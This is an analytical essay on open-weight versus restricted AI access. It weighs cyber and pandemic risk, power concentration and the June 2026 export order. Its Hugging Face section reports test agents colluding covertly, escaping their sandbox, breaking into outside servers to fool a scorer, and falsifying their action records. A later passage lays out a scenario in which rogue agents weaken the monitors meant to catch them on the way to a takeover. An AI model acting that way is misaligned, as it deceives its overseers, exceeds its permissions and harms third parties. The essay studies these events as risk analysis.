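Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected more cyberattacks, but thought they would continue existing trends at a faster pace. As evidence, he cited GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached Mythos's level of skill. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign of change. He pointed out that events could disprove the predictions of crippling attacks on infrastructure.

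In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and isn't a security expert. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies make and maintain software, though he still thinks people are good at muddling through. He notes that a flaw is only one step towards harm, because an attacker using Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would also have to get people to visit a web page containing it.

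Lambert is right that loss of control over a very capable hacking model didn't bring down society within two months. But GLM-5.3 is imperfect evidence of what an open Mythos would have done. Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models, and Mythos Preview had come out less than five months before it, so GLM-5.3 was probably weaker. Defenders had also used the months between the two releases to prepare. If Mythos had leaked in April, Glasswing's 10,000 vulnerabilities would have been available to everyone at once. Some of the calm in September may be due to the caution that Lambert considers exaggerated.

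Two months is also a short time for criminals to build a business around a new tool. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, so refusals won't hold criminals back for long. Lambert mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, but he doesn't see it as a sign of something new, because thieves have robbed that industry for years.

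Overall, the evidence fits his revised view better than his original one. A model of this class causes costly disruption, but by early November a society with functioning software companies had survived it. That conclusion covers 2026 models and doesn't extend to much stronger ones.

### What losing would look like

The damage attacks do, and whether it keeps growing after defenders have had time to respond, are better signs of whether defenders are keeping up than counts of known flaws or attempted attacks. A growing list of known flaws doesn't show that defenders are losing, because the list also grows when defenders find flaws. Millions of attempted attacks don't show it either when each one takes the attacker almost no money or effort.

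One such sign would be losses that grow faster than the economy for several years. If the $893 million in AI-linked losses that the FBI recorded for 2025 doubled every year, it would reach about $914 billion after ten years, or 3% of today's American economy. Another sign would be attacks that shut down hospitals, payments or power for longer each year, especially if new attacks came before people had repaired the damage from earlier ones. In October, most shutdowns were voluntary, and many ended once staff had installed a patch.

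An earlier warning sign would be AI continuing to find critical flaws in carefully maintained programs at the same rate after years of searching. That would mean programmers were adding flaws as fast as defenders removed them, and the defenders' advantage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would never arrive. Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote on 22 October that things would get much worse first and that organisations had to hold on for about 18 months, which makes spring 2028 a rough date for checking whether the rate has fallen. Mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended could help by then. Anthropic says it has used them to check over 100 open-source libraries, though Sundararajan cautions that a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions.

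Break-ins could also fall because towns have permanently closed their websites or clinics have moved to expensive platforms. Anyone counting break-ins should therefore also count the services that have shut down and track how much protection costs for those that remain.

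## Engineered pandemics and AI agents outside anyone's control

Most organisations got through October 2026 by patching flaws after they heard about them, and attackers still had to break into each system separately. A contagious disease spreads from person to person without the attacker's help, and an AI agent that could copy itself onto new computers might spread similarly.

### How long defenders need

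Owners patched half of the exposed PHP systems in between 4 and 16 days, depending on whose count is right. Vaccines take far longer. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but testing took most of the year. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine in early December, almost 11 months after the sequence appeared. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

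Suppose 100 people have a new virus when scientists identify it, and the total number of infections doubles every week. After 100 days the total is about two million, and after 163 days it is a billion, so a vaccine that takes 11 months comes much too late. If people slow the spread so that the total doubles every two weeks, it reaches only about 14,000 after 100 days but still passes a billion within 11 months. Slowing the spread and speeding up the vaccine therefore help much more together than either does alone. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, so the later figures are too high.

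AI agents can act within days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face found working login credentials on 10 July and had high-level access to several groups of its servers by 12 July.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The pandemic risk that wide access adds depends largely on whether AI can make unskilled people competent. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. The main tasks imitated making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with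 a harmless virus as a stand-in.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few successes show very little about AI's effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

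There were weaker signs that AI helped. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more didn't do better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

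The trial could understate or overstate the risk. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials or combine the steps into one project, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But they used models from the summer of 2025 after only four hours of training, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. Apparently nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The trial is therefore good evidence that models with high scores on written tests had not made novices competent by mid-2025, but it doesn't establish much about what anyone could do with a later model.

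### Retraining a model to do its worst

A well-funded group could also retrain an open-weight model for biological work. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss before publishing the model's weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers rewarded gpt-oss for answering unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and trained it further on biology and on searching the web.

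OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model it had judged to be below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, the two did about equally well on average. The retrained model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold.

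OpenAI had also cut the amount of biology in some of gpt-oss's training data by about half, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without the cut. A more thorough filter might work better, judging by Moonshot's own figures for hacking.

The decision to publish gpt-oss rested partly on a comparison with other open models, in which Wallace and colleagues found that it added little to what people could already download. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but it doesn't limit how much risk builds up over many releases. If ten developers each published a model 5% more dangerous than the last, each could say that it had added little, but the tenth model would be 63% more dangerous than the starting point (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63).

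The reassurance is also dated. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating one closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If open models trail closed ones in biology by around four months, about as they do in general skill, they would have reached that level around the end of 2025. This estimate is inferred from general test scores, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

### From one year to fifty

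The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The table gives the experts' median answers. The last column converts each median, p, into the chance of at least one such epidemic in 50 years if the annual risk stayed the same. It uses the formula for many independent actors, with years in place of people, which gives 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

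| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Risk over 50 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 14% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 53% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 47% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 18% |

With safeguards, the 1.25% risk would fall to 0.4%, so the 0.4% shouldn't be compared with the 1.5%. The experts also gave a higher risk for an AI that passes a written test than for one that enables half of non-experts to make a live virus, though the second is surely more dangerous. The difference is small, but it suggests that these estimates are rough.

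The first condition has already been met. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 could do so by April 2025. However, novices in Hong and colleagues' trial used o3, among other models, and it didn't make them reliably better. The experts may have overestimated how well the test predicts practical help. Their estimate implies a fivefold rise in risk, while the plausible range for AI's effect on a typical task in the trial stops at 2.6-fold. AI could still raise the risk in ways the trial didn't cover, such as by helping skilled people or helping with planning.

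The safeguards in the last row include a rule that frontier models stay closed, which matters a great deal for wide access. A society that allows open weights could still require DNA screening, but it couldn't count on the full reduction to 0.4%. If the AI safeguards and the screening each cut the risk by the same proportion, which is only a guess, screening alone would lower the annual risk from 1.25% to about 0.7%. Over 50 years, that is a 30% risk, compared with 18% with both.

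The forecasts apply only to 2028, so the 50-year figures assume the annual risk stays the same. Using a single rate also ignores uncertainty about the true rate. If the annual risk were equally likely to be zero or 3%, the average would be 1.5%, but the risk over 50 years would be 39%, compared with 53% for a fixed rate of 1.5%. Reducing the annual risk early can also lower the total considerably. Ten years at 1.25% followed by 40 years at 0.4% gives a 50-year risk of 25%.

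*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar estimate using past cases and a simple model as well as expert opinion. It considers AI that helps an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan attacks. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the added risk of 0.85%).

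An epidemic of that size would be a terrible disaster, but it would kill fewer than one person in 5,000 worldwide. The smallest event in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would kill about one in 80,000. These figures are very weak evidence about the risk of existential catastrophe. If one such epidemic in a hundred ended civilisation (an invented and probably high figure), an annual risk of 1.5% would mean a 0.75% risk of civilisation ending over 50 years. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which both experts and generalists thought biological threats less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, though they made these forecasts before ChatGPT was released.

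### Four defences that work against any pathogen-maker

DNA screening acts earliest, when a supplier receives an order. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether the DNA could help someone make a dangerous organism. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do this voluntarily and have claimed to cover about 80% of the market. The share of attackers they would stop could be lower, because a determined attacker would look for a supplier outside the group. A law covering every supplier would help much more, but at the end of 2025 neither Britain nor the United States had such a law.

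Pathogen monitoring gives people more time to respond to an attack, though it can't prevent one. If infections double every week, a society that notices an outbreak three weeks sooner can start responding when an eighth as many people are infected. Many countries started testing sewage for COVID-19 in 2020, and some airports test travellers or the wastewater from aircraft. Most of these programmes look for known diseases. Programmes that read all the genetic material in a sample, and so might detect a new pathogen, were still small in 2025.

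Cleaner air reduces the number of people each patient infects. If each patient infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If filters and ultraviolet lamps prevented 40% of infections, each patient would infect 1.8 people, and the tenth round would have about 360 cases. If early warnings then halved the number of people each patient infects to 0.9, the outbreak would die out. Airliners and operating theatres already filter their air well. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in other buildings in 2023, but it is voluntary, and most schools and offices rely on ordinary ventilation.

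The outbreak would then be smaller by the time a fast-developed vaccine was ready. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. This remains a target, and factories would still need time to produce billions of doses.

Suppose screening stopped half of all attacks, and the other three defences kept half of the remaining outbreaks below 100,000 deaths. An annual risk of 1.5% would fall to about 0.4%, and the 50-year risk from 53% to 17%, without restricting access to AI. But these defences are only partly in place. The worst case is a pathogen that spreads widely before anyone falls ill, because some of the monitoring would miss it and vaccines would arrive even later in the outbreak. Clean air would still work against it if it were airborne.

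### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face without any human ordering them to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to see what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in the system that supplied their software.

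OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for six days. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carried out the work with the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks days earlier, but they believed the automatic scorer would reject answers they had got by cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were wrong that it would reject the answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

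Some agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on anyway. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small successful falsifications. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the enormous volume of text and looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, so they may have missed something.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had early warnings. One of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related failure in early July didn't understand how significant that was. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system on 8 July, and agents regained internet access through it the same day. The company's security alert came on 19 July, more than seven weeks after the first unauthorised connection.

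Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack and that AI helped staff reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The company removed the agents and closed their way in before it knew whose they were. The agents had reached internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. So a fairly small company with an open model contained agents from one of the richest AI developers, after they had done some damage.

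This was a real loss of control, but it was unusually easy to end because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could stop the tests and lock away the weights of the model mainly responsible. Sharma (2026) points out in *From chatbots to hackers* that most such incidents in 2026 happened during deliberately difficult tests. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and at first found three in which models had broken into other organisations' systems. That is about one run in 47,000. At that rate, a billion runs would produce about 21,000 break-ins.

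Other counts suggest that misbehaviour is common, though mostly minor. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The count covers reported incidents, and people may report more after a famous one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives a much shorter list of 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' wishes, escaped their test environments or faked results.

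OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to be capable of similar attacks soon. If open models still lag by four to seven months in hacking skill, they would reach this level between November 2026 and February 2027. Few people could afford to run 1,200 agents for days, but anyone who did so with an open model could ignore a request to stop, and no developer could switch the model off.

### One rogue system among many

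If such an agent did get loose, it would share the world with many other AI systems, most of them used by people who wanted it stopped. One version of this hopeful argument, which AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, is that AI systems working for people could do whatever a rogue AI could do to gain influence, and would start with far more resources. If everyone's computing power grew at the same rate, a rogue AI that started with 0.1% of the world's AI computing power would still have about 0.1% years later.

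A rogue AI could overtake everyone else only if its computing power grew faster than theirs. If its computing power relative to everyone else's doubled every month, it would match theirs after about ten months. A large technical lead could produce growth like that, so a single rogue system may be less dangerous if others get the same technology soon after it is developed.

Defenders can also contain an agent without finding every copy immediately. As with a disease, the number of copies shrinks if each makes fewer than one new copy on average before someone removes it. If each makes 0.8, then 1,000 copies become about 107 after ten rounds. But unlike a virus, a capable agent could decide to leave a few idle copies on neglected machines and start spreading again months later, so defenders could never be sure they had removed them all. If frightened governments responded by shutting down every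 AI system they could find, they would also lose the systems best able to search for those copies.

Christiano's assumption holds only if the other systems stay loyal, and the Hugging Face attack gives some reason to doubt that they would. The agents had separate tasks and no instruction to cooperate, yet hundreds of them worked together, and some put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. Both agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and agents running the internal model took part. Comparable AI systems might help a rogue one if they came from the same developer or had learned the same habits in training. By contrast, the model Hugging Face used against OpenAI's agents came from a Chinese company, and it did the work it was given.

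Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, expects the danger to come from inside an AI company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the incidents of six months earlier. She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation on their developer's computers. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them, until they controlled the company's research. By that time, governments and armies might depend on the company's AI.

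Her percentage is a personal impression, and each of these steps could fail. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, got in each other's way, and were eventually exposed by a security alert. But if her sequence is right, outside AI systems would confront the rogue AI only after it had gained a frontier developer's computers and next model. Restricting public access to AI would do nothing to prevent this. AI systems independent of the company might help, especially if outsiders could use them to inspect what the company's agents were doing.

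A rogue AI too weak to win a contest for control might still cause a catastrophe. Destroying something usually takes fewer resources than governing it, and a system with 0.1% of the world's computing power might need only to persuade or pay a few people to make and release a pathogen. Loyal systems with the other 99.9% couldn't undo the release. People would depend on the same screening, air filters and vaccines that protect them from human terrorists.

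Wide access affects both the number of escapes and the chance of containing each one. If N operators run powerful agents, each has a probability q of losing control of one in a year, and others contain a share c of the escapes, then the expected number of uncontained escapes per year is N × q × (1 − c). Going from ten operators to 1,000 multiplies that number by 100 unless containment improves. To match the risk from ten operators with 90% containment, 1,000 operators would need 99.9%. More operators also mean more defenders, but they can raise containment that far only if most of them are watching for rogue agents and their own systems don't share the flaw that let the agent escape.

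## Whether access to AI models spreads power

Everyone who downloads a model gets the same model, but each person can run only as many copies as their computers allow. Supporters of open models hope that wide access will stop a few firms or states from controlling the AI everyone depends on. Wide access is least likely to prevent this where the number of copies matters more than how good each one is.

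### Ten agents and a hundred thousand

Suppose a small firm and a very large one use the same model. The small firm can afford to run ten AI agents at a time and the large one 100,000. If each agent needed one chip rented at $2 an hour (invented figures), the small firm would pay $480 a day and the large one $4.8 million.

For much everyday work, the difference hardly matters. Ten agents may be enough to check the small firm's contracts, keep its accounts and answer its customers, and another 99,990 would have nothing to do. Extra agents also can't speed up work that has to happen in order. If a project has s days of steps that must follow one another and w agent-days of work that can be shared out, n agents finish it in

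s + w/n days.

A laboratory project with 50 days of waiting for results and 50 agent-days of analysis would take ten agents 55 days and 100,000 agents just over 50. Rewriting a huge body of old software might involve 10 days that extra agents can't shorten and 10,000 agent-days of work that they can share. That would take ten agents 1,010 days and 100,000 agents about ten.

The large firm gains most in searches and contests. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance per day of finding a serious flaw in widely used software, and there are plenty to find, the large firm finds ten a day and the small one finds one every 1,000 days. In a contest, such as bidding for advertising space or racing to patent a drug, a firm's success depends on how much it does compared with its rivals. If each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, the small firm wins about once in 10,000 tries.

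Cheaper computing helps the small firm with the first kind of work but not with contests. If computing became ten times cheaper, the small firm could run 100 agents and take on jobs once too big for it. But the large firm could run a million, so the small firm's chance of winning the contest would not change.

Some crimes also take only a fixed amount of AI work. A gang that needs ten agents to rob a clinic is just as dangerous when a cloud company can run 100,000, unless somebody uses those agents to protect the clinic. Wide access could therefore spread the power to do harm more evenly than the power to compete or govern.

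### Who owns the machines and earns the money

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The best-known model developers mostly rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

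The use of AI chips is less concentrated than their ownership. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. That leaves a great deal of capacity for other work, including running open models. But most of it belongs to the same few owners, who can raise prices or turn customers away.

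The leading developers' share of the world's computing power may also grow quickly. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's supply and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Anthropic has already agreed to rent one entire data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

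Revenue is concentrated too, with OpenAI and Anthropic far ahead of their Chinese rivals. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's founders plan to keep 50.1% of the votes after it goes public, though a separate trust elects most of the board.

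Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. About 250 of them paid at least $10 million each. Many more firms are therefore buying AI in quantity, but some buy far more than others. These figures give only a partial picture of how widely businesses use AI, because they leave out firms that spend less or run open models themselves.

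Cheap open models narrow the difference in scale somewhat, because a small firm can run more agents for the same money. But large firms can download those models too. The price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply, but Epoch AI notes that renting chips became about 30% more expensive per hour in 2026. This increase probably hurts small firms more than developers with long contracts.

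### What a few months' lead is worth

In most markets, a lead of a few months in AI gives a company little advantage. A law firm whose AI is four months out of date may lose a few clients, but it can catch up when the next open model appears. The lead matters more if AI speeds up AI research.

Suppose the amount of useful work the leader's AI can do doubles every d months, and a follower takes the same path L months later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

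2^(L/d).

If AI capability doubles every year, a leader who is four months ahead has AI that can do 1.26 times as much as a follower's. If AI research sped up until capability doubled every month, the same four-month lead would let the leader's AI do 16 times as much, and if it doubled every two weeks, about 256 times as much.

Even this assumes that the follower can keep pace. AI developers race to find improvements by trying many ideas and keeping the few that work. A university running ten agents on an open model would fall further behind a company running 100,000, even if both started on the same day with the same model. The company would also have good reason to stop publishing or selling its best models, which would lengthen the public's lag.

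The signs from 2026 are mixed. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a security model released that November, to build working exploits for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. They exploited more than five times as many flaws as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. A fivefold gain in about four months is very fast, but it concerns hacking rather than AI research, and the researchers may have searched harder the second time. Growth in computing could also explain much of the recent progress, since OpenAI's supply grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

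On Epoch AI's index, the gap between the leaders' models and the public's widened only slightly between October 2025 and June 2026. It should have widened rapidly if the leaders' AI were already speeding up their research in a way followers couldn't match. This is fairly good evidence against a runaway lead up to that point, though a company could be making faster progress with models it hasn't released.

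A chip shortage might also slow the leaders. Once they use most of the world's supply, they can grow only as fast as factories make more. Epoch AI calculates that spending on AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. That would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Developers could still make progress with the chips they had, and a leader whose AI found more efficient methods would need fewer new ones.

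### Access by invitation

Most people can't use some AI models at all. OpenAI, for example, rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, one level above its predecessor, and offers it only through Daybreak, its trusted access programme.

Daybreak has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and investigating break-ins. Red also lets customers simulate attacks and develop exploits. When GPT-6 Cyber came out on 5 November, OpenAI gave it to a small group of approved Red customers and said the rest would get it within weeks. The Indian Express reports that all Red customers could use the older GPT-5.6 Cyber in the meantime.

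Anthropic and Google have similar programmes. *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with safety limits* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs Project Glasswing with the US government and used it in June to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking.

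These programmes can help people who would never be admitted to them. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high-severity, and everyone who uses Firefox benefits as Mozilla fixes them. The researchers also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI has reported 304 critical Linux findings to the kernel's maintainers, with proposed fixes. These counts may not cover the same flaws, so it's unclear how many of the new ones the maintainers still don't know about.

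Outsiders benefit much less when the vulnerable code is private. A clinic's booking system gets no such inspection unless the clinic or its supplier is admitted, and a clinic without security staff would probably struggle to qualify. It could use an open model instead, but open models trail the best closed ones by several months in hacking skill.

Admission also makes defenders dependent on the developer, which decides who counts as a defender and which tasks are legitimate, and can change its mind. A security company that builds its business around GPT-6 Cyber would be in serious trouble if OpenAI removed it from the list. Such a company could turn to one of the two competing programmes, but all three developers are American, so a single government could interfere with every programme.

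### The order of June 2026

The US government showed in June how quickly it could restrict access to a model. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5 for Glasswing's members. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

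Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access to Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

The two sides disagree about the reason. According to the government's account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. An official told Axios in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the government had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had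 to stay locked down until the government's own security was stronger.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that the method allowed only routine defensive work. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic says every weaker model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same with that flaw. If so, the order kept very little from attackers while taking a tool away from defenders. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, whereas Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern.

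The order also had a doubtful legal basis. The Commerce Department treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that a user receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. The department had taken the opposite view of remote software in three published opinions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and Congress was still considering a bill to give it this power. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask what standard the department had applied and whether unrestricted open-weight models had similar abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

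Anthropic negotiated the return of its models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, dated 26 June, that let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still talking with the government about when Glasswing's foreign members could use Mythos 5.

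In return, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its most powerful models and substantial computing power for tests. This gave the government more influence over future releases without a new law.

The order affected a product used by hundreds of millions of people but no model that anyone had already downloaded. This is strong evidence that open weights can protect people from suddenly losing access. They offer less protection to people who rent machines to run the models. A government that can order a developer to cut off foreigners might try the same with a cloud company, and the five largest owners of AI chips are all American.

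### States without their own models

Foreign governments had little say in this. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence just as other countries have learned that Washington can withdraw it within days. They consider losing access mainly a future danger, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failures such as unpatched systems. The French president nevertheless warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

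Few countries could solve the problem by training their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a leading model cost $500 million to train today, one trained in three years would cost $4 billion to $21 billion. They also report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind such models.

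Running models is far cheaper than training them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states control the data centres where their hospitals and ministries use AI, and keep open-weight models as a backup. They also suggest that these states negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with neighbours, train specialists and keep investing in ordinary security.

The guarantees may be the weakest part of this plan. A company can't keep a promise if its government forbids it to, and a government can break its own promise in a crisis. Europe built the Galileo satellite navigation system because the United States, though an ally, could still deny others its GPS signal.

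An open-weight backup is harder to take away, but it becomes outdated without new releases. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Beijing could also restrict future releases. A state that started four months behind the frontier and got no new models for a year would be 16 months behind. Its hospitals could keep using the old model because most of their work isn't competitive, but its cyber defenders might face attackers with newer models.

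By sharing computing power, ten countries that can each run 10,000 agents could together match the large firm's 100,000. But if all ten were attacked at once, they would have to agree whose networks to defend first.

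## Wide access with chronic harm compared with concentrated control

A small state that runs a downloaded model has to put up with hackers who can download it too. If a few firms or governments controlled every capable model, the state might face fewer hackers, but it would need their permission to use a model to defend itself.

Some people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fear both outcomes. He wrote in January 2026 that once millions of people could carry out biological attacks, there would be a serious risk of a major one within a few years, perhaps with millions of casualties. In the same essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me."

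### Five criteria

The table compares wide access and concentrated control as policies, including their risks, because a government can't guarantee the outcome of the policy it chooses. It would be unfair to compare the hopeful version of wide access, which avoids existential catastrophe by definition, with a concentrated outcome that might include one.

| Criterion | Wide access with chronic harm | Concentrated control |
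|---|---|---|
| Everyday harm | More fraud, break-ins and outages | Less private crime, but higher fees and perhaps abuse by officials |
| Unrecoverable disaster | Many people might be able to cause one | Few could cause one deliberately, but the controllers could lose control of their AI or rule badly forever |
| Who bears the losses | Mostly households, small firms and weak states | Everyone outside the controlling group |
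| Political freedom | Greater, unless fear of crime leads to heavy surveillance | Depends on whether courts and voters can restrain the controllers |
| Correcting mistakes | Laws and defences can change, but nobody can recall published weights | The controllers can withdraw a faulty model at once, but others may be unable to remove the controllers |

Concentrated control would probably lead to less everyday harm than wide access if the people in charge are reasonably honest. The improvement would be gradual because criminals would keep the open models they already had.

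The risk of unrecoverable disaster is harder to compare, because under wide access it builds up over time, while much of the risk of concentrated control comes at the start. As an invented example, suppose concentrated control brought a single 20% chance of permanent misrule and no other risk, and wide access brought a 0.5% chance of unrecoverable disaster every year. Wide access would be safer over the first 44 years and more dangerous over any longer period. But if defenders halved the yearly risk every decade, the total risk would never reach 10%, and wide access would remain safer. The ranking can therefore depend on how much we expect defences to improve.

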